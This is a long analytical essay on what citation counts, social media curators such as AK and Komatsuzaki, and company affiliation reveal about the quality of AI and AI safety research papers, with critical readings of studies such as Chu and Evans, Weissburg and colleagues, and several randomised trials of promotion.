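In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. The less-cited half's share of citations fell from 44 per cent to just over 20 per cent. Across all subjects, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers also became more stable as fields grew. The year-to-year correlation was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

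New papers were less likely to become top-cited in large fields, and the few that did got there quickly. Chu and Evans estimated from papers published in 1980 that a successful paper takes a median of nine years to reach the top 0.1 per cent by citations in a field of 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a field of 100,000. They suggest that overloaded readers make sense of new work by relating it to papers they already know, which puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage. They also suggest that when many new ideas arrive together, they compete for attention, so none can build a following gradually.

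The most-cited papers in large fields may keep their ranks for reasons other than field size. Fields tend to grow as they get older, and a mature field may settle on standard references however many papers it publishes. Chu and Evans found an effect of size even after allowing for time, but they accept that their data cannot rule out other causes. Some of the stability may also be arithmetic. In a small field, the fiftieth most-cited paper may collect only a few citations a year, so one or two more can change its rank, while in a large field the gaps between papers are wider.

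Critics have concentrated on another of Chu and Evans's findings, that papers in large fields are less disruptive. The disruption index compares the number of later papers that cite a paper but not its references with the number that cite both. A high score means that the paper has displaced the work it built on. Chu and Evans predicted that 49 per cent of papers would have a positive score in a field of 1,000 papers a year, and 13 per cent in a field of 100,000. But *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), by Alexander Petersen and colleagues, shows that the index falls automatically as reference lists get longer, as they have for decades. In their analysis, disruptiveness rose slightly between 2005 and 2015. This is a serious problem for the claim about disruption, but not for the findings on citation shares and rankings, which don't use the index.

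It is also unclear how much a stable list of top papers matters, since a field can progress while its most-cited paper stays the same. Chu and Evans point out that the most-cited article in molecular biology, a 1976 description of how to measure small quantities of protein, has ranked first every year since 1982.

AI safety on its own is too small a field for Chu and Evans's result to apply. The three big machine learning conferences accepted 744 safety papers in 2025. Even by ETO's broad definition, only about 9,000 safety articles are published worldwide each year, well below the field sizes at which Chu and Evans found the strongest effects. But artificial intelligence as a whole is one of the ten largest subjects in their data. Safety papers compete in that larger field mainly when they are meant for machine learning researchers in general rather than for alignment specialists.

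### What citation counts miss in alignment

A citation count covers only what a database has indexed, and databases differ a great deal in what they index. Google Scholar includes preprints and working papers. Feenberg and colleagues used it to collect their data because Scopus and Web of Science left out working papers at the time.

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) tried to measure the field by searching all three databases with queries designed for Scopus. The journals with the most technical safety papers were *Expert Systems with Applications*, *IEEE Access* and *Neurocomputing*, and popular techniques included decision trees and fuzzy systems. Few alignment researchers would recognise this as their literature. Juric and colleagues warned that much of the interesting work appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments, which made people more likely to reinvent old ideas.

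Forum posts, which outnumbered alignment papers on arXiv in 2022, are the largest gap in citation counts. A post can shape what people work on for years through links, replies and conversation, none of which adds to a citation count. Researchers sometimes cite posts in papers, but search engines handle those references unreliably. Most of the theoretical work that Kirchner and colleagues mapped was on the forum, so a reader who sorts by citations will undervalue theory relative to experiments, even if the two are equally good.

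Citation counts can also be misleading for articles on laboratories' own websites. Google Scholar combines the citations to different versions of a paper only if it matches them as the same work. Otherwise a web article and its arXiv copy have separate counts, and the less familiar version can look as if nobody has read it.

This happened with some of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits papers. The database of safety papers described earlier began with about 350 papers. Its creator then collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of these, and used the language model Claude to pick out the ones about safety. The search found most of the Transformer Circuits papers through their arXiv copies but missed two. It found nothing from Distill, an online journal that published influential interpretability work. The arXiv copies had almost no citations, presumably because people were citing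 the web versions, so a former member of the Transformer Circuits team had not noticed them.

### Reading a count in a paper's first year

In their first few months, most papers have at most a handful of citations, and differences between such small numbers are largely due to chance. Suppose one paper attracts citations at twice the rate of another and each citation arrives independently. If the expected totals so far are four and two, the first paper will be ahead only 73 per cent of the time. If they are 40 and 20, it will be ahead more than 99 per cent of the time. Real citations are not independent, because members of a research group often cite the same papers, so readers need larger counts to be equally confident.

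A citation count of zero is no reason to skip a paper that is a few months old. After a year, it is weak evidence that few people have built on the work, provided the reader has checked for other versions of the paper. Even then, the paper may have influenced unfinished projects.

A high count in the first year is more informative, because it shows that other researchers noticed the paper quickly and probably means that more citations will follow. Haque and Ginsparg found that a statistical model based largely on early downloads could predict the later citation ranking of arXiv papers moderately well, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.58, and that the time to a paper's first citation was also highly predictive. But a paper can get its early readers by luck, as the ones at the top of arXiv's lists did, so a paper that is likely to be highly cited isn't necessarily good.

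A citation count doesn't show whether a researcher used the paper's method, listed the paper among ten others, or argued that it was wrong. This is easy to check for a new paper. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar link to the citing papers, and when there are only five, a reader can look up each citation in a few minutes.

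## Social media posts and paper curators

A new paper usually has no citations for months, but thousands of people can see a post about it on X (formerly Twitter) within a day. Researchers have studied papers in machine learning, physics, medicine and ecology to see whether such posts bring them more readers and citations. These studies don't separate AI safety papers from the rest, so the findings apply to alignment research only as far as its papers circulate in the same way.

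### From preprint to post

Authors usually put a preprint on arXiv and announce it on X themselves. *Effects of Research Paper Promotion via ArXiv and X* (Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz, 2024) linked computer science conference papers to records from arXiv and X. When authors tweeted about their own paper, 99 per cent of the time it was on the day the preprint appeared. Many preprints appeared around the conference's submission deadline, before any reviewer had seen them. By 2022, 78 per cent of the computer science papers had at least one tweet.

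Other accounts then pass the paper on. Many are bots that post every new paper in an arXiv category, so a bot's post about a paper is no evidence of its quality. *GitScholar* (Guandalino, Müller and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 330,000 tweets from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned arXiv. Nine of the ten most active accounts were bots, and those nine posted about 58 per cent of the tweets.

For *Position*, Iain Weissburg and colleagues looked for human curators on X who had a large audience, regularly shared new arXiv preprints, and did not mainly promote their own work. Only AK and Aran Komatsuzaki qualified. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK shared 9,171 different papers, about five a day, and Komatsuzaki shared 1,273.

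Half of the shared papers appeared in the curators' feeds within 24 hours of their release on arXiv, and 95 per cent within a week. At that speed and volume, the curators can hardly have read most of the papers closely. They probably choose papers by the title, abstract, figures and authors' names, which their followers could also check.

AK also selects papers for Daily Papers, a page on Hugging Face (a website that hosts AI models and datasets) where users vote for the new papers they like. The page's selections are therefore not independent of AK's posts on X. AK also posted 65 per cent of the papers that Komatsuzaki shared, so a follower of AK who added Komatsuzaki would have seen only about 450 extra papers in almost five years.

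### Whether curated papers receive more citations

Weissburg and colleagues had complete records for more than 8,000 of the papers that AK and Komatsuzaki shared. They compared them with matched controls, using nine characteristics:

- the year, the venue and whether the paper was free to read, which had to be identical;
- the number of authors, the first author's citations and h-index, and the highest citations and h-index among all the authors, which had to fall in the same band (an author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each);
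- the subject, for which a program paired papers with similar titles and abstracts.

The papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, or 1.7 times the median of 14 for their controls, which were similar papers that neither AK nor Komatsuzaki had posted. The papers that Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31 citations, or 2.6 times the median of 12 for their controls.

Some of the pairs were not very similar. A paper on how much of their training data language models memorise was matched with a control on data augmentation, the practice of enlarging a dataset with altered copies. A Microsoft paper on scheduling AI work across the company's data centres was matched with a control on machine learning for very small devices. Weissburg and colleagues could not match papers by institution because too many affiliations were missing or inconsistent. They also did not match preprint dates, so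 a paper that reached arXiv six months before its conference had six months longer to collect citations than a control that first appeared at the conference.

They next estimated how much sharing raised a paper's chance of being "highly cited", using three thresholds. The table shows the estimates before correction for hidden differences in quality, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The last two columns show what each gap implies if the threshold is a percentile of shared papers and controls combined.

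| Threshold for "highly cited" | Gap in percentage points | Shared papers above it | Controls above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 19 (15 to 24) | about 60% | about 40% |
| Top quarter | 16 (13 to 20) | 33% | 17% |
| Top tenth | 9 (6 to 12) | about 15% | about 5% |

Shared papers were about one and a half times as likely as controls to reach the top half by citation count and more than two and a half times as likely to reach the top tenth, so their relative advantage was larger at the higher threshold. Weissburg and colleagues conclude that sharing does less for papers with very high citation counts. That is true of the difference in percentage points, but this difference has to shrink as the threshold rises, because only a tenth of papers can be in the top tenth.

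### Using review scores to allow for quality

Curators may simply pick better papers. To allow for this, Weissburg and colleagues used a negative outcome control, a second outcome that depends on the same hidden merits as citations but that sharing cannot change. They chose the average score that conference reviewers gave the paper. If shared papers also had higher review scores, the difference in scores would show how much better they were to begin with, and one could subtract it:

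effect = E[Y − N | A = 1] − E[Y − N | A = 0]

Here E means the average over a group of papers, and A is 1 for shared papers and 0 for controls. Y is 1 if a paper's citations are above the chosen threshold and 0 otherwise, and N is defined the same way for review scores. Suppose shared papers are 19 percentage points more likely to be highly cited and 4 points more likely to have high review scores. The estimated effect of sharing is then 19 − 4 = 15 points.

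Weissburg and colleagues tried every combination of the three citation thresholds with three similar thresholds for scores. The corrected effects were smaller than the uncorrected ones, but all were still positive, and none of their confidence intervals included zero.

The correction depends on how well review scores measure quality. Only 939 of the 7,222 pairs, or 13 per cent, had scores for both papers, and these came from eight large machine learning conferences. Some of the conferences did not use numerical scores, so the team converted their ratings to numbers, with 7 for an "accept" and 5 for a "borderline accept". The uncorrected estimates of 19, 16 and 9 points probably come from these 939 pairs too, because their confidence intervals are about as wide as a sample of that size would produce. Intervals from all 7,222 pairs would be little more than a third as wide.

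Shared papers and controls did not differ significantly in their scores, which Weissburg and colleagues take as evidence that the matching had equalised quality. But reviewers often disagree about the same paper, and this noise makes a real difference in quality look smaller. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.4 with quality, and shared papers are better by a quarter of a standard deviation. Their scores would then be only a tenth of a standard deviation higher, and a comparison of 939 pairs would miss a gap that small about four times in ten. Even if citations followed quality perfectly, though, that difference in quality would explain only about 10 of the 19 points, so noise in the scores is unlikely to account for the whole result.

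A more serious problem is that the qualities that attract citations differ from those that impress reviewers. The subtraction works only if a paper's hidden merits raise its chance of being highly cited and its chance of being highly scored by the same number of percentage points. A paper that comes from a famous laboratory and includes easy-to-use software may attract many citations without impressing reviewers, who often don't know who wrote it. If AK and Komatsuzaki favour such papers, the corrected estimate is still too high.

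The formula could also underestimate the effect of a curator's post. Many preprints appear around the submission deadline and curators post quickly, so some reviewers may have seen the post before they scored the paper. If it made them more generous, the formula would subtract part of the real effect. Weissburg and colleagues accept that without a randomised trial they cannot be sure that sharing caused the extra citations.

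### Promotion in computer science and physics

Bagchi and colleagues asked the broader question of whether a paper gains citations when anyone tweets about it. They assembled 18,113 computer science conference papers and 501,766 physics journal articles, and estimated the effects from all the computer science papers and a tenth of the physics ones. They counted each paper's citations in its first five years, and their citation data ended in 2022, so the papers in this analysis date from 2017 or earlier, before AK and Komatsuzaki began the posting that Weissburg's team studied.

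The researchers used a doubly robust method to compare tweeted papers with similar untweeted ones. One model predicted a paper's citations from whether anyone had tweeted about it and from its characteristics, including its authors' earlier citations, conference or journal, subfield and date. Another used the same characteristics to predict whether anyone would tweet about the paper. Combining the two models gives an estimate that is right on average if either model is right.

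Tweeted computer science papers gained an estimated 44.4 ± 8 extra citations over five years, while tweeted physics papers gained 6.9 ± 3.5. Physics papers have fewer citations overall, but the effect was also smaller relative to the average count, at 29 per cent compared with 58 per cent in computer science. Among the tweeted computer science papers, those tweeted by their own authors gained 28.4 more citations than the others. In physics, the authors' tweets made no clear difference.

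These figures probably overestimate the effect of a tweet. A doubly robust method cannot correct for a cause that neither model includes, such as an unusually useful result. The study's estimate for revising a preprint on arXiv provides an informal check. Revising brings a paper little publicity, yet Bagchi and colleagues used nearly the same method and found 18.4 extra citations in computer science. They suggest that feedback had improved the papers, or that authors put more work into revising important ones. If important papers also attract more tweets, the same bias inflates the 44.4 estimate.

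Tweeted and untweeted papers were also hard to compare. Some of the characteristics, such as the total followers of everyone who tweeted about a paper, are necessarily zero for a paper without tweets. Given one tweeted and one untweeted paper, the model identified the tweeted one 97 per cent of the time in computer science and 99 per cent in physics. Hardly any untweeted papers resembled the tweeted ones, so the estimate relies heavily on the models' predictions of how tweeted papers would have done without tweets.

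### Randomised trials in other fields

Randomised trials avoid selection bias, but most come from medicine and the life sciences. The table shows the average number of citations in each trial. The trial by Luc and colleagues appears twice because its results are in dispute.

| Trial | Papers | Promotion | Promoted papers | Controls | Citations counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonia and colleagues | 130 | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2 years |
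| Luc and colleagues, as published | 112 | One tweet and 11 retweets | 3.1 (gain) | 0.7 (gain) | 1 year |
| Luc and colleagues, recounted | 112 | One tweet and 11 retweets | 5.5 | 4.9 | 2.4 years |
| Neurosurgery trial | 177 | One tweet from the journal | 5.4 | 7.1 | 2 years |
| Branch and colleagues | 550 | One tweet from a scientist | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3 years |
| Kudlow and colleagues | 3,200 | Paid links on journal websites | 48.1 | 37.5 | 3 years |

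*If I tweet will you cite later?* (Tonia, Van Oyen and colleagues, 2020) found that promoting a public health journal's articles on social media had no effect on their downloads or citations. But the journal's Twitter account had only about 400 followers when the trial began, so few people can have seen the posts.

Jessica Luc and colleagues reported a far larger effect for articles from two journals of heart and chest surgery. Twelve surgeons with about 53,000 followers between them tweeted or retweeted half of the articles, which gained 3.1 citations in a year, against 0.7 for the rest. The publishing consultant Phil Davis then rebuilt the dataset from a published list of the articles and found almost no difference between the groups, as he described in The Scholarly Kitchen's *tweeting study yields no benefit* (2020). The trial was supposed to include only original research, but 16 of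 the articles were editorials. Luc and two colleagues stood by their data in a letter to the journal, which Davis reported in *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally* (2020). Davis's recount is more convincing, because citations accumulate and a fourfold advantage after one year should still have been visible after two.

Two other trials of journal articles found no significant gain in citations. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, the promoted articles had fewer citations than the controls, but the difference was small enough to be chance. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* covered 162 articles, and after about a year the median was one citation in both groups. Promotion did raise their Altmetric scores, which measure online attention, largely tweets.

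*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial most like ordinary scientific tweeting, which the researchers ran on their own accounts. Eleven life scientists, with an average of about 15,000 followers, each chose a journal. Every month, a random number generator picked five of the journal's new articles, and the scientist tweeted about one in their usual style and left the other four as controls. The final sample was 110 tweeted articles and 440 controls. The scientists' followers did not know about the experiment.

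Among the journals with daily download figures, people downloaded a tweeted article 3.9 times as often as its controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the next day. Three years later, the tweeted articles had 12 per cent more citations on Google Scholar and 7 per cent more on Web of Science, but neither difference was statistically significant.

That result doesn't show that tweets have no effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the Google Scholar data are consistent with anything from 10 per cent fewer citations to about 35 per cent more. Branch and colleagues estimated that detecting a real difference of 12 per cent would have taken 330 tweeted articles (1,650 including controls), and detecting one of 7 per cent would have taken 770 (almost 4,000 including controls). Even trials of that size would have had only about an even chance of a significant result,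 and an 80 per cent chance would have required trials more than twice as large.

Kudlow, Brown and Eysenbach (2021), in *Citation Advantage of Promoted Articles in a Cross-Publisher Distribution Platform*, ran a much larger trial, but not on social media. They paid to place links to 1,600 articles beside related articles on other journals' websites. The promoted articles averaged 60 clicks each over six months. They had 50 per cent more citations than the controls after one year and 28 per cent more after three. In engineering and computer science they had 23 per cent more after three years, but with only 400 articles the difference could easily have been chance. The trial excluded preprints.

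There are two reasons for caution about this trial. All three researchers had created or worked for TrendMD, the company that sells the links. The groups were also, by chance, unequal from the start. Nearly half of the overall difference came from health and medical articles, where the promoted articles already averaged 3.1 citations before the promotion began, against 1.9 for the controls. An early lead in citations tends to grow, so part of the 28 per cent difference would probably have appeared without any promotion.

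### Why the results disagree

The studies of computer science found gains of more than 50%, while most of the trials found small gains or none. Selection explains some of the difference, because curators look for papers that people will want to read and can notice things the matching missed, such as a striking demonstration or a large improvement on a well-known problem. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that scientists with more followers and citations tend to tweet about papers with higher citation impact. Their tweets may have caused part of that impact, but these scientists may also be good at spotting papers that will be widely cited.

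AK and Komatsuzaki have far more followers than the scientists in Branch's trial, but follower count is a poor guide to how many people open a paper. In that trial, the account with the most followers, about 39,000, averaged two clicks per tweet, while an account with fewer than 10,000 averaged 54. *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research* looked at 1,599 articles and found that those with more tweets had more citations, but that the follower counts of the accounts that tweeted them made no significant difference.

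It also matters how many of the followers write papers in the same area. Branch and colleagues point out that scientists with more than 10,000 followers typically have as many followers from the general public as from science. An account that posts only machine learning preprints probably has a larger share of followers who write machine learning papers. The links in Kudlow's trial also reached people already reading about a related subject.

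Fields differ in how quickly attention can turn into citations. Machine learning researchers can read a preprint, cite it and post their own paper within a few months, while in many medical fields this takes years. Bagchi and colleagues found that the yearly citation gain from tweets grew over a paper's first four years in computer science but not in physics, and they suggest that word of mouth spreads papers further in computer science. Either cumulative advantage or a difference in quality that readers recognised gradually would produce this pattern.

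Finally, most of the trials were too small to detect a modest effect. Their results are compatible with a gain of 10 or 20 per cent, which would matter to an author but is far below the 70 per cent gap between the papers AK shared and their controls.

A post by AK or Komatsuzaki probably does increase a machine learning paper's citations, but by less than the matched comparison suggests. The natural experiments with arXiv's daily lists are also evidence that early visibility has a real effect. A curator could measure the effect of posting by listing suitable papers each day and posting a random half of them.

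### Likes and stars as signs of quality

Even if posts bring a paper more readers, its number of likes may be a poor measure of its merit. Guandalino and colleagues removed the 30 most active bots from their collection of tweets, which left posts about 52,000 papers, and compared each paper's likes with its citations a year later. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), and among papers with at least one like it was close to zero (0.035). Having no likes was therefore not a sign that a paper would be cited less. However, the papers came from every subject on arXiv, and a subject whose researchers cite heavily but rarely use Twitter would weaken the correlation.

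They found a better early signal on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects they like. For AI papers from mid-2024 to mid-2025, a paper's citations after a year had a correlation of 0.37 with the stars of the projects that mentioned it. They also trained a model to pick the 1,000 papers that would have the most citations after a year. In the first weeks after publication, adding GitHub data to the papers' citations and their authors' records raised the share of correct picks by up to 12 percentage points.

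GitHub stars would still be a poor way to compare different kinds of alignment research. GitHub projects mentioned 77 per cent of AI papers within a year and nearly all of the most-cited 1 per cent, but missed almost half of the most-cited physics papers. Coverage of mathematics was also low. A proof about idealised agents or a proposal for an international treaty usually has no code to star, so sorting safety papers by stars would favour experiments, much as sorting by citations does. People can also buy or fake stars.

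It is unclear how well the older findings about likes describe X today. In a 2023 survey of almost 9,200 scientists who used Twitter, cited by Branch and colleagues, more than half had recently left or cut back, and 46 per cent had opened an account on another platform. X also no longer gives researchers free access to its data, which makes these studies harder to repeat with recent posts.

### Whose work the curators share

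Weissburg and colleagues compared the author countries of papers that AK and Komatsuzaki shared with those of all AI preprints from 2018 to 2021. American work consistently made up a larger share of both curators' selections than of the world's output, even as the American share of that output fell. The size of the difference is uncertain because many papers had no recorded affiliation, and researchers who worked abroad for an American organisation counted as American.

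Among papers where the team's software could guess the first author's gender, the first author was a man on about 80 per cent of those AK shared and 81 per cent of those Komatsuzaki shared. In the United States, men made up 77 per cent of new computing PhDs and 76 per cent of computing faculty. The differences are small, the software is less accurate with non-Western names, and the papers came from all over the world, while the comparison figures are American. Outside AI, *Using social media to promote academic research* found no evidence that people on Twitter shared articles less when more of the authors were women.

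The curators' choices don't seem to depend on a handful of authors. The five people whose work AK shared most often were Sergey Levine, Furu Wei, Jianfeng Gao, Luke Zettlemoyer and Ziwei Liu, who together account for at most 4 per cent of the papers AK shared. Komatsuzaki's top five were Zettlemoyer, Quoc Le, Yi Tay, Wei and Mostafa Dehghani, who together account for at most 10 per cent. All of these people publish a lot, so a curator who chose papers at random would also share many of theirs. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety.

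Both curators built their feeds from arXiv preprints, so safety researchers need other sources, such as newsletters written for their community, to find work published elsewhere.

Several of the most-shared authors worked at Google or Microsoft during those years. This doesn't prove that the curators favoured large companies, because those companies also produce many of the papers that other researchers want to read. Testing for such a preference would require comparing equally good papers from famous and obscure institutions, which Weissburg and colleagues could not do with their affiliation data.

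## The authors' laboratory or university

Papers from the best-known AI companies, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, receive far more citations than papers from leading universities. This may be because the companies' papers are better or more useful, or because readers favour a famous name. There is evidence for both explanations.

### What readers infer from the name

A leading AI company's name on a safety paper suggests that the authors had plenty of computing power and could test the company's newest models, perhaps before their release. This inference is usually sound. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) examined 173 influential language and vision models. Companies produced 25 of those from 2022, while universities produced two. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You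 Need*, few universities have been able to afford the fixed costs of AI research since the rise of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data.

The same access makes company research hard to check. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out that only the companies have their models' usage logs, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results. Outsiders can rarely repeat work that depends on these, so readers have to take more on trust than they would with a university's experiment on a public model.

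Readers may also assume that colleagues inside the company checked the paper. Internal review can catch mistakes, but a company also has reasons to withhold findings that would embarrass it or help its rivals. Readers don't learn what it withheld. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they mention reporting that the company may be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons.

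A company can apply a new safety method to its own models, so its papers are more likely to affect practice. A policy researcher might sensibly read a mediocre paper from Anthropic before a better one from an unknown group. In that case, the extra attention reflects the paper's relevance and isn't necessarily a distortion.

### How large the citation gap is

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies and six American universities. The team used keywords and a language model to class 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, a category that included privacy, bias and governance as well as alignment.

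Each institution received credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI received credit for half the paper and half its citations. The table shows the results for all the generative AI papers.

| Organisation | Papers (share of authorship) | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
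| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 22 |

The university averages ranged from 17 at New York University to 30 at the University of Washington, close to Microsoft's average. So the gap is mostly between a few laboratories and everyone else. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more total citations than any of the universities, mainly for work on alignment and on testing models. But only Google DeepMind published more papers than every university.

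Companies might choose subjects that attract more citations, so Strauss and colleagues controlled for topic when they estimated how likely company and university papers were to be among the most-cited 1 per cent. The chance was at most about 2 per cent for university papers and as high as 9 per cent for company papers. They call this a 4.5-fold increase in the odds, but 4.5 is the ratio of the two probabilities, and the odds rise about 4.8-fold.

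These estimates are rough. The top 1 per cent contains only about 94 papers, and the model divides them between two groups and nine topics. The model also does not account for the year of publication. Because Google DeepMind published less towards the end of the period, its papers were probably older on average and had longer to collect citations.

The dataset also has large gaps. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, a free research database. It had no Anthropic papers, so the team took Anthropic's and OpenAI's publications from the companies' websites, but they did not do the same for Meta. They also seem to have missed an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's average from 278 citations to more than 470. The gaps probably make the companies' lead look smaller than it is, but the missing OpenAI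 paper also shows how much one paper can change an average.

In *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications*, Färber and Tampakis (2023) compared about 72,000 AI papers by university authors, 1,500 by company authors and 3,800 by both, all published since 2012. The company papers averaged 83.6 citations and the university papers 17. Google produced nearly one in seven of the company papers and received most of their citations. Without Google, the company average was 41. These averages are more sensitive to a few famous papers than medians would be.

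Färber and Tampakis also looked separately at five leading AI conferences. Company papers there averaged 80 citations and university papers 24, but the median was five for both. A small number of highly cited papers accounted for the difference in averages. The company group included many little-known firms, so the result might not hold for Google DeepMind or OpenAI alone.

More experienced authors and larger teams explain part of the citation gap between company and university papers. Liang and colleagues modelled the citations that 149,303 AI conference papers received in their first three years. Company papers had about 30 per cent more citations than university papers before adjustment, and about 20 per cent more after the researchers allowed for the number of authors, their experience and h-index, the subfield and the year. (These percentages assume that the published figures use natural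 logarithms.) Papers by mixed company and university teams had the most citations, about 39 per cent more than university papers after the same adjustments.

### Papers that companies pay for

Companies also fund research at universities. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied 49,811 papers published at ten AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 and identified each paper's funders from its acknowledgements. Papers with industry funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that acknowledged no funding.

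They also report that 12 per cent of industry-funded papers achieved high citation rates, compared with 4 per cent of other funded papers and 2 per cent of unfunded ones. These figures appear to be each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The industry-funded group had an index of 570, meaning that 570 of its 4,801 papers had at least 570 citations each. An h5-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so dividing by that number favours the smallest group, here the industry-funded one. The medians are a better guide, and they suggest that industry-funded papers had a twofold advantage over other funded papers.

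Funding type explains little of the variation in citations between individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and interpret this as 13.3 per cent of the variance, but the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 per cent.

Readers rarely check the acknowledgements when deciding what to read, so the funder's name can't directly explain much of the gap. The money may have paid for better experiments, or companies may have chosen to fund researchers who were already successful. Some of the papers probably also had authors who worked at companies, and readers could see that affiliation.

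Gnewuch and Ruas describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, because it cites other industry-funded papers more than the rest of the literature does. The difference was only about two percentage points, and the tendency to cite within the same group was even stronger among papers with other funding or none. Liang and colleagues grouped papers by the authors' employers instead, and did find a stronger tendency among company teams to cite one another, which they call an "industry bubble".

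### Company papers also attract more attention online

Färber and Tampakis also had Altmetric scores for about 13,000 of the papers they studied. Company papers scored 28.6 on average and university papers 12.0, but the median was 3 for both groups. There were only 294 company papers, and one of them scored 3,051, more than a third of the group's total. Without it, the company average would be about 18.

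Company papers were still slightly ahead when compared by rank, which limits the influence of such outliers, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Eleven per cent of company papers were in the top fifth for both citations and online attention, compared with 6 per cent of university papers.

A famous employer, a lively discussion on X and a high citation count therefore give a reader less evidence than three independent signals would. Suppose each signal correlates with quality at 0.4. If their errors were independent, the average of the three would correlate with quality at 0.60. If the signals instead correlated with one another at 0.7, the figure would be only 0.45, hardly better than one signal alone. The real overlap is probably smaller than that, since Färber and Tampakis found only a weak correlation between Altmetric scores and citations.

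### Whether ideas from Big Tech spread further

A citation shows that someone noticed a paper, but not that they took up its ideas. In *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023), Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues at two universities in Warsaw tried to measure how ideas spread. They tracked words and phrases, which they call memes, such as "fairness" and "deep learning", through the abstracts of 166,455 AI papers. Their Big Tech group contained 17 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

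They calculated a sticking factor for each phrase and each group of authors. They took all the papers that cited at least one of the group's papers containing the phrase, and calculated the share that also used it. If 100 papers cite a Big Tech paper with "fairness" in its abstract, and 30 of them also have "fairness" in theirs, the sticking factor is 0.3.

Across all phrases, sticking factors did not differ significantly between Big Tech and university papers, but the two groups often wrote about different things. Among phrases that both groups had used, Big Tech's had the highest sticking factors of any group and universities' had the lowest. Giziński and colleagues conclude that the usual account of Big Tech dominating AI research is too simple.

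The method used to compare shared phrases may by itself make ideas seem to spread better under a famous name. University authors wrote almost 98 per cent of the papers, and Big Tech authors working alone wrote about 0.5 per cent. A paper that cites one of these rare Big Tech papers on fairness probably cites many other papers on fairness too, so it is more likely to be about fairness in the first place. This would raise the sticking factor of a small group even if nobody cared who had written the papers.

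### Whether company papers change the direction of research

Chow and Poon wrote *Visibility Is Not Disruption* as an undergraduate project at the University of Hong Kong, finished in 2026. They used 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021 to ask whether the papers that receive the most attention also redirect later work. The table shows their adjusted estimates of a paper's chance of reaching the top tenth for its year by citations and by the disruption index, both measured over the paper's first five years.

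| Authors | Top tenth by citations | Top tenth by disruption |
|---|---|---|
| University only | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| University and company | 15.4% | 7.8% |
| Company only | 19.3% | 7.8% |

Company papers were twice as likely as university papers to be among the most cited, but about a quarter less likely to be among the most disruptive. How much the second result matters depends on whether the disruption index measures anything useful.

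The formula for the index, which Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics*, explain in detail, is

disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. Scores run from −1 to 1. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 120 cite only its references, the score is (60 − 20)/200 = 0.2.

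R is meant to lower the score when many researchers keep citing the older work and ignore the new paper, but Leibel and Bornmann point out that it raises the score when B is larger than F. If 20 papers cite only the new paper (F), 60 cite both (B) and 120 cite only the references (R), the score is −0.2. If R rises to 720, the score rises to −0.05, so the paper looks more disruptive even though more researchers have ignored it.

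*The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) explains that longer reference lists lower the index by increasing R. Chow and Poon compared papers only with others from the same year, which removes the effect of reference lists growing over time but not any difference between the reference lists of companies and universities. A paper whose references are missing from the database has no B or R, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* describes how such papers distorted earlier results. If OpenAlex lacks reference lists for university papers more often than for company papers, this alone could produce the gap Chow and Poon found.

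*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that the score also becomes less reliable as more citations don't reflect real influence. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that the concept of disruption itself is too vague to measure.

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) tests whether the index gives high scores to breakthroughs that experts have recognised. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the index scored between 0.26 and 0.79 across six lists of breakthroughs. It did worse than chance on two of them, including *Science* magazine's Breakthrough of the Year. A rival measure that the paper promotes scored at least 0.94 on every list.

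Researchers who use the same index disagree about companies. Liang and colleagues found that company papers had an average disruption score 42 per cent higher than university papers, the opposite of Chow and Poon's result. Both results could be correct, because Liang's team compared unadjusted averages for conference papers, while Chow and Poon compared the top tenth of a broader collection after adjustment.

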